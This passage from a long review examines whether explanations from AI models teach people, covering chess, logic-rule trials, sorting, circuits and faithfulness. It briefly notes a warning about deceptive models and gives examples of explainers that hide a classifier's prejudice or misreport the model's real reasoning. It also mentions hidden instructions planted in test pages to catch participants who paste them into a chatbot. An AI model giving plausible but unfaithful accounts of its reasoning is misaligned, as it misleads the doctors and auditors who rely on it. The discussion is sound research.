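Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. Four participants are enough to show that some of the world's best players can get better at predicting AlphaZero after studying a handful of examples, but too few to estimate how much a typical grandmaster would gain or to tell which concepts people can learn.

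### Examples without words

The grandmasters were given positions and moves but no name or description for any concept, so they had to form the idea themselves. Students in ordinary chess training also solve a series of puzzles on one theme, but a human trainer can usually say what the theme is.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a sensible developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The detour seems to lose time, but the pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king. This later lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. The sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

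In a second puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares the sacrifice of a pawn in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues suggest that both plans exploit the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, but admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two have in common. They also found a connection between the concept and the known one of gaining space. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards, so a player can apparently make some progress with a concept that its discoverers can't properly define.

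Teaching without words avoids the risk of a fluent but wrong explanation, but it also makes it hard to check what the player has learned. A player who solves two of the four puzzles might have grasped half of AlphaZero's idea, or a simpler idea that happens to give the same moves in those positions.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people need new words for concepts like these, because existing words lead them back to existing ideas. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It would name a new chess concept, estimate what the player already understands, and set puzzles slightly beyond that level while the player asks questions. Nobody has tested this hypothetical tutor. Kim and colleagues warn that the approach relies on a cooperative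 model and could miss important behaviour in a deceptive one. Schut and colleagues suggest a simpler addition, which is to let players try their own move and see how AlphaZero answers it. This would show them why the natural move fails, much as contrastive explanations do.

### Strategies that people can pass on

Chess concepts may be unusually hard to learn from examples. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues tested a much simpler strategy on 1,155 members of the public, this time with a control group (*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, 2025). Participants made ten moves through a network, and each link they followed raised or lowered their score. The best strategy was to accept three early losses of 50 points to reach links worth 400 points each. People dislike losses, and only one of the 600 participants in the all-human groups discovered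 the strategy. A small reinforcement learning program found it in about five minutes by training on 1,000 networks.

The researchers arranged participants into populations of five generations. In half of the populations, three of the eight members of the first generation were machines. Each person in the later generations chose a member of the previous generation, watched and copied their moves, and then solved new networks alone. In nine of the 15 populations that had started with machines, people were still using the strategy in the last generation, while the other six populations had lost it.

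Nobody explained the strategy in words, but when asked how they played, about 30% to 50% of people in each later generation of these populations described deliberately accepting losses. So people can learn an idea from examples alone well enough to state it, at least when the idea fits in one sentence. In pilot experiments, people found easier strategies without any machine, and couldn't learn ones that needed long, exact sequences of moves. Only strategies between these extremes were worth teaching, and the novelty and teachability filters select for much the same range in chess.

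### Outside games

Experts in other fields have had fewer chances to learn from superhuman models, but one of the clearest cases is in eye medicine. Given one retinal photograph from a man and one from a woman, a neural network can tell which is which about 97% of the time, according to figures in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026). Ophthalmologists can't normally do this better than chance, as *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) notes. *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), from the Canadian health research institute VCHRI, describes a project that used such a network to find visible differences and then taught them to ophthalmologists and non-experts, who both improved.

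The retinal task has an advantage over chess because the patient's recorded sex gives a correct answer that doesn't depend on the model. But the 2026 paper still calls the features behind the networks' predictions elusive, so the lessons probably cover only some of them.

Another eye study, *Deep Learning–Based Clustering of OCT Images for Biomarker Discovery in Age-Related Macular Degeneration* (2024), asked specialists to describe groups of retinal scans that a network had sorted without using any clinical labels. Two teams looked at ten scans from each group, with attributions, and suggested up to three features that the scans shared. They answered in established clinical terms, which makes the results easy to use but could hide anything those terms don't cover. The study did not test whether the specialists had learned a new skill.

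In the natural sciences, most recent work is about getting knowledge out of a model. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) gives the example of Evo 2, a model trained on biological data, in which researchers at the company Goodfire found biologically meaningful structure. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, favour methods that search for a short equation describing the data or the model. They would accept some loss of accuracy for a simple mechanism that applies widely, as Galileo did when he left air resistance out of his account of falling objects. A short equation is also much easier to teach than a direction in a space of 16,384 activations.

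A rule found with these methods can describe a model perfectly and still be false, as *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) warns. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) calls the record of interpreting scientific models mixed, and also points out that interpretability explains the model and not the world. Chess largely avoids this problem because AlphaZero's strength is good evidence that its plans work, and anyone can test a plan by playing it out. A biologist who learns a rule from a model has to run experiments to find out whether it is true.

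*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes testing this kind of teaching by whether scientists taught by an AI can solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that were beyond them before. For a rule taken from a biology model, the test's correct answers would have to come from laboratory experiments, because scientists could otherwise score well by learning the model's mistakes.

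## Trials of machine explanations on people

In 1988, Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, set out three standards for programs that learn. A program meets the *weak* standard if its predictions improve as it gets more data. To meet the *strong* standard, it must also express what it has learned in symbols, such as logical rules. The highest standard, *ultra-strong machine learning*, also requires that the people the program teaches do better than people who study the same data on their own.

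*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reported the first program to meet the ultra-strong standard. The program used *inductive logic programming*, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. One such rule is that X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of Z and Z is a parent of Y. The researchers disguised this relation as made-up chemistry and asked 22 students to work it out from examples. Only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 correct answers out of seven, which rose to 5.24 after they read the rules the program had learned from the same examples.

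Practice may explain some of this improvement, since these students answered similar questions twice, but it can't explain most of it, because a separate group of 21 students who got the rules before their first questions averaged 4.33. A bigger concern is that the students may have looked up the rules rather than learned them. People in another of the paper's experiments could see the rules while they answered, and the description of this experiment doesn't mention the researchers taking the rules away.

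### Helpful and harmful explanations in a game

Ai and colleagues removed the explanations before their test. In their first three trials, which used noughts and crosses, they found no consistent effect on undergraduates, German schoolchildren or online workers. They suspect that the adults already played too well to improve much and that the children struggled to take everything in.

They then disguised noughts and crosses as the *Island Game*, in which two players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands. Each territory has one or more resources, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. A program called MIPlain learned rules for positions that a player can win in one, two or three moves. Its rule for a two-move win is to create two pairs at once while leaving the opponent with none. A pair is two of the three territories needed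 to win, with the third still free. The opponent can block only one pair, so the player completes the other.

Each participant chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, then chose moves in the original 15 again, now rotated or mirrored. During training, everyone found out which of two moves was right. One group also saw text and pictures, derived from MIPlain's rules, showing why the right move wins and what the wrong one leads to. The researchers analysed 58 of their 90 online workers, 29 in each group, leaving out people whose starting scores were unusually high or low.

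The explanations helped with two-move wins (p = 0.028) and made no detectable difference to one-move wins. People who had seen the explanations got worse at three-move wins (p = 0.005). None of the participants who were asked to describe their strategies in writing described a three-move win well. Ai and colleagues think people had learned only part of that strategy, and that this did more harm than knowing none of it.

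### A limit on complexity

To explain these results, Ai and colleagues propose a *cognitive window* with two limits. One concerns the size of the explanation. Suppose an explanation has n rules, and each rule follows one of m templates, with up to j conditions built from p basic concepts. The number of possible sets of rules is then

m^n · p^((1+j)n).

For the Island Game, m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, so each extra rule multiplies the number by 32. The two-move strategy takes two rules, giving 1,024 possibilities, and the three-move strategy takes seven, giving about 34 billion. Ai and colleagues expect an explanation to do harm once it exceeds a certain size, which depends on the learners. From participants' written descriptions, they estimated the limit at two rules for the online workers and four for a small group of students.

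The other limit is that an explanation helps only if applying it takes less mental work than solving the problem from the basic rules of the game. The two-move explanation meets this condition because looking for two pairs saves a player from imagining several moves ahead. The one-move explanation doesn't, because it amounts to looking for a winning move, which people would do anyway.

The window fits all three results, but the researchers set the size limit using the same experiment it is supposed to explain. The formula is also an odd measure of how hard an explanation is to learn, because it counts the possibilities someone would have to search to discover the strategy, and a reader is given the strategy. Seven rules may simply be too many to remember after studying them briefly.

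If an explanation's size is the problem, an intermediate concept that shortens it should help. Muggleton and colleagues tested this on 78 students. Defining a great-grandparent takes eight rules in terms of mothers and fathers, but only three with the extra concept "parent". The shorter definition had only a marginally significant advantage (p = 0.09), and only in the hardest version of the test. However, the students could see the rules throughout, so the shorter definition couldn't help by being easier to remember.

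### Teaching a sorting method in stages

Another way to keep explanations small is to teach a complex skill in parts. Ai, Langer and colleagues tried this in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) with *merge sort*, a method computers use to put items in order by merging short ordered rows into longer ones. To merge two rows, the computer repeatedly compares the first remaining item of each and takes the smaller one. Participants had to arrange fruits by weight using only a balance scale, so they couldn't rely on familiarity with numbers.

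The researchers recruited 124 online workers and analysed the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to average. Half of the participants learned merging before sorting, and the other half learned sorting first. Within each half, some people also saw explanations of merging, which came from rules that a program had learned, but nobody saw explanations of sorting.

People who had learned merging first did significantly better on the final sorting test (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting. Ai and colleagues had predicted that explanations wouldn't improve merging, which is so simple that an explanation offers no shortcut. The result agrees with the prediction, but with about 40 people on each side of the comparison, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

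The researchers also compared the order in which people weighed the fruits with the steps of known sorting methods. The table shows the method whose use grew most in each group.

| Group | Method | People who used it in training | People who used it in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging first, with explanations | Quick sort | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Merging first, no explanations | Merge sort | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
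| Sorting first, with explanations | Dictionary sort | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Sorting first, no explanations | Insertion sort | 7 of 19 | 18 of 19 |

Quick sort divides the items into those lighter and those heavier than a chosen one, then sorts each part. Insertion sort adds one item at a time to an ordered row. Dictionary sort does the same but finds each item's place by repeatedly halving the row.

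Ai and colleagues see the rise of quick sort as a benefit of combining explanations with the better order, because in the group that had both, answers that resembled quick sort scored 0.83 on average, compared with 0.73 for other answers (1 is a perfect order). But in the group that had neither, insertion-sort answers also scored higher than the others (0.88 compared with 0.64). The researchers also examined several methods in each group and reported the most striking results.

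Explanations don't seem to have led people to merge sort. Among those who learned merging first, merge sort accounted for 2.5% of test answers with explanations and 10% without. In a later paper, Ai and colleagues still cite this study as one in which explanations helped people rediscover merge sort.

### Long and short explanations of fault-finding

In the earlier trials, the explanations of games and merging came from templates that experts wrote by hand. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) describes a trial in which language models wrote the explanations. An inductive logic programming system first learned programs that encode a strategy for finding faults in electrical circuits. Two language models specialised for code described these programs in plain English, and another model turned the descriptions into an explanation. The researchers compared the resulting explanations with short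 ones written by experts.

Each circuit has one faulty gate, which passes on no current, so a lightbulb stays dark. Adding power at a chosen point helps to show where the fault lies. The best test splits the possible locations into two equal groups. If the smaller group contains a share p of the locations, the test is expected to provide

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. With eight possible locations, a split of four and four gives 1 bit, and a split of one and seven gives 0.54. Participants' scores are these values, rescaled so that the best available test in each circuit scores 1. This makes the score rather forgiving, since the one-and-seven split still earns more than half marks.

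The researchers recruited 150 people online and excluded six for being very slow. Of the remaining 144, 40 studied on their own, 62 got the language models' explanations and 42 got the short ones. Everyone received visual feedback on practice questions, with extra highlights for the two groups that got explanations. Then, without the explanations, people chose tests for five circuits, followed by five systems of water pipes with a clog and five ordered lists with a number to find. The same halving strategy works for all three, so the pipes and lists test whether people can transfer it.

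In their *pre-registered* main analyses, which they had committed to in advance, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups on any of the three tasks. The other comparisons in the table are exploratory. "Strong starters" are the 56 people who did best on their first question, and d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Comparison | Pre-registered | Result |
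|---|---|---|
| All three groups, circuits | Yes | p = 0.32 |
| All three groups, water pipes | Yes | p = 0.85 |
| All three groups, lists | Yes | p = 0.41 |
| Short explanations against self-study, strong starters, circuits | No | d = 1.08, p = 0.046 |
| Short explanations against long ones, strong starters, circuits | No | d = 0.97, p = 0.038 |
| Short explanations against self-study, strong starters who read slowly, lists | No | d = 1.35, p = 0.046 |
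| Short explanations against self-study, strong starters who read quickly, harder water-pipe questions | No | d = 1.26, p = 0.052 |

The pre-registered results don't rule out a useful benefit, because with groups this small the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. Among strong starters, the long explanations were no better than self-study on circuits (p = 0.75), while the short ones apparently had a large effect.

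Ai and colleagues attribute this contrast to *cognitive load*, the demand a task makes on working memory. The short explanation of how to choose a test is 38 words long. Its method is to note the sizes of the two groups each test would produce, then pick the test whose smaller group is largest. The language model's version is more than 300 words long, includes four invented tools with names like "Group Size Calculator", and repeats its main point several times.

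But length may not have been the only problem, because the long explanation appears to be wrong about how a test divides the gates in circuits that branch. Suppose gates 1 and 2 both feed gate 3, which needs current from both of them to light the bulb. If adding power just after gate 1 lights the bulb, then gates 2 and 3 must be working and gate 1 is faulty. According to the long explanation, a successful test clears only the gates that get all their power from the test point. No gate here does, so any of the three could still be faulty. The short explanation correctly puts gate 1 in a group of its own. To isolate the effect of length, a trial would have to compare long and short explanations with the same correct content.

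### Does prior skill decide who benefits?

The finding about strong starters suggests that explanations help people who already have some grasp of the task. Ai and colleagues use the first question to judge how well someone adapts to a new task. They seem to mean the first test question, which people answered after studying the explanations. If so, the explanations could have influenced who counted as a strong starter, and random assignment would no longer guarantee a fair comparison. The proportion of strong starters did not differ significantly between the groups, which is somewhat reassuring.

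The results for reading time are harder to believe. The short explanations seemed to help slow readers with lists and quick readers with water pipes, which would be surprising if the benefit depended on careful reading. Dividing 56 people by both group and reading speed leaves about nine in each cell, and chance can easily produce large differences between groups of nine.

The earlier trials give little evidence about the effect of prior skill. In the game and sorting studies, the researchers removed people at both extremes before the analysis. They suggested that the noughts-and-crosses trials failed because adults knew too much and children too little, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves had exceptional prior skill, but that study had no weaker players to compare them with.

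### What language-model judges prefer

Before the circuits trial, three language models rated the explanations for qualities such as accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They generally rated the full system's explanations higher than those a single language model had written directly from the learned programs. For the Island Game and the sorting task, they also rated the full system's explanations higher than the templates from the earlier trials, which they rated as short on context and depth.

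Yet the templates had helped people with two-move wins, and the highly rated circuit explanations had no detectable benefit. Ai and colleagues conclude that the judges' ratings don't predict what people learn. The evidence is indirect, because nobody tested whether people learn from the new explanations of the game or of sorting. For circuits, the judges used the short expert texts as model answers, and the published comparisons don't include a score for those texts. So the trial doesn't show that the judges ranked the long circuit explanations above the short ones, although their criteria favour detail.

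The judges also missed serious errors. One explanation described a method of counting gates that fails in many circuits, but the judges gave it 8, 6 and 9 out of 10. The researchers therefore checked the highest-rated quarter of the explanations by hand. For one of the three lessons, they passed over high-scoring explanations that ignored the structure of the circuit. The text they chose instead is the one that appears to go wrong when a circuit branches, so checking by hand didn't fully solve the problem either.

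These judges were early-2025 models such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Current models would probably catch more of the errors, but it is less clear that they would choose 38 words over 300 if told to reward depth and detail.

### Skill after AI help ends

People might also learn from explanations they see while working with an AI, without a separate lesson. Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, tested this with 1,200 online workers, who had to tell apart three similar species of wild bee. Each person labelled ten photographs alone, ten with the help of an image classifier, and ten more alone. Two of the six groups saw only the classifier's prediction, with or without its confidence. The other four also saw an explanation that, depending on the group, either showed three similar photographs from the training data or marked visual features as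 relevant or irrelevant.

People labelled more bees correctly with the classifier's help, but adding explanations made no noticeable difference. When the help ended, accuracy returned to about its starting level in all six groups. Explanations that showed similar photographs seem to have encouraged people to copy the classifier's answers. People who saw them agreed with 63% or 69% of its wrong predictions, depending on how the system chose the photographs, compared with 47% and 52% in the two groups without explanations.

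This study gave workers little chance to learn. They saw only ten photographs with explanations, half of which were difficult for the classifier, and Chiaburu and colleagues don't mention telling them which labels were right. The workers also earned just six cents per set of tasks. Heat maps did teach people in some experiments by Mac Aodha and colleagues, who showed twice as many images and gave the correct labels.

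Few randomised experiments have compared what people can do alone after an AI has explained something with what they can do after it has only given answers. Those that exist suggest that withholding the answer matters more than adding an explanation. The bee study, Gajos and Mamykina's experiments with meals and the school mathematics experiment with hints all fit this pattern. The trial of contrastive explanations is an exception, because people learned even though they could see the AI's recommendation.

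*AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) summarises two other studies with opposite results. Undergraduates who used an AI physics tutor designed for particular lessons did better on an immediate test than students in an active-learning class. In a randomised study of programmers learning an unfamiliar library, those with AI assistance did worse on a later quiz. The studies differed in subject matter, AI system and comparison group, so their results can't show what the explanations contributed.

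The trials with the game, sorting, circuits and bees all tested people in the same session as the teaching, so they don't show how long any skill would last. Longer-term evidence comes mainly from studies with weaker designs. *Verification Learning Theory* cites a month-long study by Rani and colleagues in which conversations with an AI improved people's judgements of claims while the AI was available, but their unaided accuracy on new claims fell over the four weeks. The study had no comparison group, so the AI may not have caused the decline.

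*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares how well students retained two kinds of mathematics before and after the release of ChatGPT. In supervised tests, students became less likely to correctly answer questions that AI can easily solve, relative to questions that it can't. In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to the easily solved questions instead rose by 85% relative to the others, most likely because students used AI during those tests.

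In trials that recruit people online, participants might consult a chatbot during a test they are meant to take unaided. In the circuits trial, Ai and colleagues hid instructions in some questions. These instructions would take effect only if someone copied the page into a language model. People who failed too many of these and other checks could not continue.

### Reading without effort

People may also fail to learn from explanations because they hardly read them. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty cite research showing that people often ignore AI explanations, much as they skip privacy policies, and prefer simple explanations that take little effort. If so, a shorter text might help because more people finish it. None of the trials above can show whether a long explanation fails because the cognitive load is too high or because people don't try to absorb it.

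Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty also point to evidence that people can learn more by producing an explanation than by receiving one. *Practice Less, Explain More* (2026) tested a version of this idea with 92 people learning calculus. One group practised without explaining, another chose explanations from a menu, and a third wrote their own and got feedback from a language model. Each group had 60 minutes.

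All three groups improved, and their scores on the final test did not differ significantly. One kind of new problem left out information needed to solve it. On these problems, people who had written explanations scored 11.9 percentage points higher for their explanations than people who had only practised (p = 0.030), but they weren't significantly better at choosing the right answer (p = 0.183). Writing explanations takes time away from practice, so similar scores after an hour may mean that explaining roughly made up for the lost practice.

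## Teaching usefulness and faithfulness compared

In the Island Game and merge sort trials, the explanations described rules that a program had learned, and people who followed those rules got the right answers, so the same text could both describe the program and teach the task. But some models get most answers right in a way that people shouldn't copy. An explanation of such a model can describe what it does or teach people what works, but not both.

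### A classifier that ignores the bird

Suppose a classifier tells ducks from pheasants by the background alone, answering "duck" if the picture shows water and "pheasant" if it doesn't. A test set has 50 pictures of ducks and 50 of pheasants, and the background fits the species in 90 of them. Of the other ten, five show a duck on grass and five show a pheasant in front of a lake, and the classifier gets all ten wrong.

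Three groups of people study other pictures with the classifier's answers, then take an unaided test on these 100 pictures. The first group gets no explanation, the second reads "It looks at the water", and the third reads "Look for webbed feet". Suppose people with a rule apply it perfectly and know nothing else about ducks, and people without one score 80 on either question.

| Explanation | Predicts the classifier | Names the bird |
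|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 |
| "It looks at the water" | 100 | 90 |
| "Look for webbed feet" | 90 | 100 |

For predicting the classifier, the water explanation has a teaching usefulness of 20 points and the feet explanation has 10. For naming birds, the figures are reversed.

An explanation can help people predict a model only if it contains true information about which inputs lead to which outputs. The feet explanation contains some, because the classifier answers "duck" for 45 of the 50 birds with webbed feet. But the explanation gives a false reason for those answers, and people who rely on it mispredict all ten of the classifier's mistakes, the cases an auditor would most want to find.

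An explanation does not have to be faithful to help people name birds, and a faithful one may not help. People who follow the feet explanation name every bird correctly, even though it misdescribes the classifier. The water explanation describes the classifier correctly, but it helps people name birds only when backgrounds usually match the birds. In a zoo where they match half the time, people who follow it would do no better than guessing, though it would be just as faithful.

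These figures depend on the learners knowing nothing else about ducks. Someone who can already recognise a duck would learn from "It looks at the water" to overrule the classifier when a duck is standing on a lawn. As Chen and colleagues argued, the person then supplies the information about where the model errs.

### When a minimum of faithfulness costs nothing

One way to pursue both goals is to choose the most useful explanation among those that are faithful enough:

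maximise U(e) subject to F(e) ≥ τ.

U(e) is the teaching usefulness of explanation e, F(e) is its score on some measure of faithfulness, and τ is the lowest faithfulness score we accept. If the most useful explanation already scores at least τ, requiring F(e) ≥ τ doesn't reduce the usefulness we can achieve. Otherwise, the requirement reduces it by the difference in usefulness between that explanation and the most useful one that scores at least τ.

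Let F be 1 if an explanation names what the classifier uses and 0 if it doesn't. If people need to predict the classifier, the water explanation is both more useful and more faithful, so the constraint doesn't reduce usefulness. If people need to name birds, any τ above zero rules out the feet explanation, and usefulness falls by 10 points. This loss would disappear if the classifier itself relied on webbed feet. In general, the same explanation can meet both goals on a task when the model is right for a reason that people can also use.

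The trade-off also disappears if the explainer can give one true sentence about the classifier and another about ducks, such as "The classifier looks at the water. You should look for webbed feet." People who remember both sentences and don't confuse them score 100 on both questions. Much of the apparent conflict between teaching and faithfulness comes from trying to do both with one sentence.

However, an unfaithful explanation can reliably teach a task only if whoever writes it has another source of knowledge about the task. The reinforcement-learned teachers of Cetin and colleagues were given the answer and wrote explanations for it, so they could teach a method without reporting how any model had found the answer. Nobody could have explained AlphaZero's new chess concepts this way, because the model was the only source. An unfaithful account of AlphaZero's play might contain good chess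 advice, but only by luck. So although faithfulness isn't logically necessary for teaching a task, it matters a great deal when the model has learned more about the task than anyone who could correct the explanation.

### Faithfulness as help with prediction

The constraint requires a measure of faithfulness, F. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) count an explanation as faithful if it helps predict the model's answers to similar questions. By this definition, faithfulness is close to teaching usefulness when the learner wants to predict the model.

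In their test, a language model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer and predicts what the first model would say about a similar patient. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the *normalised simulatability gain*,

NSG = (Acc_with − Acc_without) / (1 − Acc_without),

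where Acc is the share of correct predictions. Like the gain that Macina and colleagues measured for tutors, this is a share of the possible improvement. It is negative if the explanation makes predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues took their similar cases from real datasets, and each case differed from the original in at most two features. They tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Five models, some of them also among the 18, acted as predictors. Every model's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. No model could score 100% on this last measure, because models sometimes answer the same question differently. The researchers estimated that one model, which scored 36%, could have scored at most 78%.

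For 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

The bird example shows how much this measure depends on the test cases. With the 100 pictures above, the water explanation has an NSG of 1. The feet explanation has an NSG of (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5, so it counts as half faithful to a classifier that ignores feet. Now suppose the background fits the species in only half of the test pictures. People without an explanation scored 80 on both questions, so they must have predicted the classifier's answer correctly on 75 of the 90 fitting pictures and five of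 the ten others. At the same rates, they would score 67% on the new set, while people who look at feet would score 50%. The NSG of the feet explanation would fall to −0.5, and that of the water explanation would still be 1. A test of faithfulness therefore needs plenty of cases where the stated reason and other likely reasons lead to different answers. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that the validity of any such evaluation depends on the choice of test cases.

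They also tested whether a model explains itself better than an outsider could, by replacing each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 30% to 36% on average, depending on the family, and the outsiders' scored 28% to 33%. This consistent difference suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. But the outsiders' explanations gave roughly nine tenths of the benefit, even though those models could only infer the reasons. The predictors probably learned mostly how language models in general judge such cases, which helps with prediction but doesn't describe what happened inside one particular model.

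### Matching outputs and matching mechanisms

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two things that people call faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally faithful* if following it produces the same outputs as the model. It is *explanatorily faithful* if its steps also match the steps inside the model, which requires the intermediate results at each stage of the explanation to be close to the network's activations at the corresponding layer.

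Suppose a second bird classifier detects grass and labels a picture "pheasant" if it contains any and "duck" if it doesn't. If every picture in the test set shows either water or grass but not both, the two classifiers give the same answers. "It looks at the water" is then behaviourally faithful to both classifiers but explanatorily faithful only to the first. People who read it would predict the second classifier's answers perfectly, and no test on these pictures could reveal that the explanation is wrong about how that classifier works.

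The two classifiers would disagree on a picture taken in snow. With neither water nor grass in view, the first would label the bird "pheasant" and the second "duck". So a teaching explanation can be wrong about how a model works and be no less useful, as long as new cases resemble the ones it was checked on. But the mechanism matters to an auditor who wants to know how the model will behave on different kinds of cases.

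An auditor doesn't have to study a list of activations to understand a model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression. They say a good explanation is much shorter than the data it accounts for and lets people reproduce or predict those data. But they add that compression isn't enough, because a zip file is also shorter than the original and doesn't help anybody understand it.

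### Who wants an explanation to be plausible?

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that plausibility is an incentive of the explainer, not a property of the explanation. People explain things for several purposes, including teaching, assigning blame and persuading. Someone who asks why a model gave an answer usually wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right. An explainer rewarded for being convincing has a different goal from its reader.

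Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented review that praises a film about the history of Iran and says the writer was only disappointed that it was so short. A classifier labels the review negative because it associates "Iran" with negative reviews. An explainer that has learned to imitate human highlights picks out "disappointed" instead. The reader concludes that the classifier innocently misinterpreted a word, and never learns about the prejudice. They compare the difference to the one between a mistake and a lie, and consider it an ethical matter.

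Explanations of the bird classifier could mislead people in the same way. Suppose the classifier calls a pheasant a duck because there is a lake behind it. An explainer that imitates people would highlight the bird, and the reader would think the classifier had misjudged its shape. By this argument, the close match between SMaT's highlights and human ones is no evidence that SMaT's are faithful. The argument doesn't count against "Look for webbed feet" as a lesson about ducks, but a reader who took that sentence for an account of the classifier could be misled.

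Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, think the right balance depends on the reader, with students needing plausible explanations and doctors needing faithful ones. In their student example, a language model asked for the value of 5! may have memorised the answer, but reporting this wouldn't teach anyone about factorials. Students are better off reading that 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120.

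Agarwal and colleagues give an example for doctors in which a model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. Its explanation lists the white blood cell count and serotonin levels, but the model actually used the day of the week of the appointment. A doctor who reads this explanation might accept a prediction they would have rejected if they had known about the weekday. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the problem to training on human text and human ratings, which rewards explanations that sound right but does not directly reward accurate reports of the model's reasoning.

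The bird example supports the division between the two readers. A beginner learning about birds needs to know about webbed feet, and a ranger deciding whether to accept the classifier's answer needs to know about the water. However, "plausibility" seems to be the wrong word for what the beginner needs. Suppose a student reads that 5! is 5 times the number below it times the number above it. That also gives 120 (5 × 4 × 6), and a beginner might well find it convincing, but the same rule gives 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 for 4!, which is really 24. The ordinary explanation teaches well because it is true of factorials in general. Students need explanations that are true of the subject and easy to follow, and a plausible explanation can be false.

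Many readers also belong to both groups. A junior doctor who works with a diagnostic model is learning medicine while deciding whether to trust the model, and may not separate the two tasks.

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which studies the detection of fake reviews, calls a similar choice the "explanation dilemma". It warns that people may find a faithful explanation arbitrary and be unable to use it, while an explanation that follows human habits may have little to do with what the model did. The second problem is easier to miss because readers like those explanations.

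### Simplifications and falsehoods

Even an explanation meant only to be faithful has to leave things out. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed the mathematical definitions researchers use for properties of explanations in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* They define complexity by the effort it takes to understand an explanation, and note that it is often in tension with faithfulness. How much to leave out depends on the reader. A loan applicant wants a short list in which every item would change the decision. A scientist studying a model of proteins may prefer a long list with some false leads, since they can rule those out later but can't investigate something missing from it.

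A less complete explanation can teach people more about the model. Suppose the bird classifier's rule about water has several exceptions, such as ignoring small puddles, which together affect four pictures in 100. People who read only "It looks at the water" predict the classifier's answer correctly on 96 pictures. Suppose people who read the rule with all its exceptions get all 100 right if they remember everything, but only 80 if they get muddled. The complete version then does better on average only if more than 80% of its readers remember everything.

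Completeness can also make a bad explanation look good. One popular test of faithfulness inserts a word into a model's input and, if the model's answer changes, checks whether its explanation mentions that word. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, point out that a model can pass every time by repeating the whole input as its explanation. Readers then can't tell which words affected the answer. Their alternative tests give a model a higher score if it mentions words that changed its answer more often than words that didn't.

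Short explanations can leave out what a reader needs to know. In an example from Siegel and colleagues, a model was used to classify whether a description of an older man sweeping the ground implied that he was outdoors. Its original answer was that the text didn't settle the question. When the researchers described a building in the scene as "greyish", the answer changed to yes, with a probability of 94%. The model's explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and it didn't mention the colour. A person summarising the reasons would probably have left out the colour too, because it looks irrelevant, as the background of a bird photograph does.

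We can tell a simplification from a falsehood by changing the feature that the explanation names. If we replace the water with grass, the bird classifier nearly always changes its answer, so "It looks at the water" is a simplification even though it omits the puddles. If we edit the bird's feet, the answer stays the same, so "It looks at the feet" is false. Ordinary test scores separate the two less clearly, because the simplified rule scores 96% and the false one scores 90%. A learner can also add the exceptions to a simplification later, but would have to unlearn a falsehood.

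In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much inaccuracy in explanations people can tolerate. They showed 200 people line graphs that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. One peak or valley in each graph determined its class, but it was surrounded by random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heat map marked where to look without showing whether the important part was a peak or a valley. The researchers shifted the marked region by different amounts for different groups. After practising on 20 graphs with feedback, people predicted the class of 20 new ones with the heat maps still visible, so the test didn't measure how well they could do unaided.

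| Overlap with the part that mattered | Correct predictions (guessing gives 50%) | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

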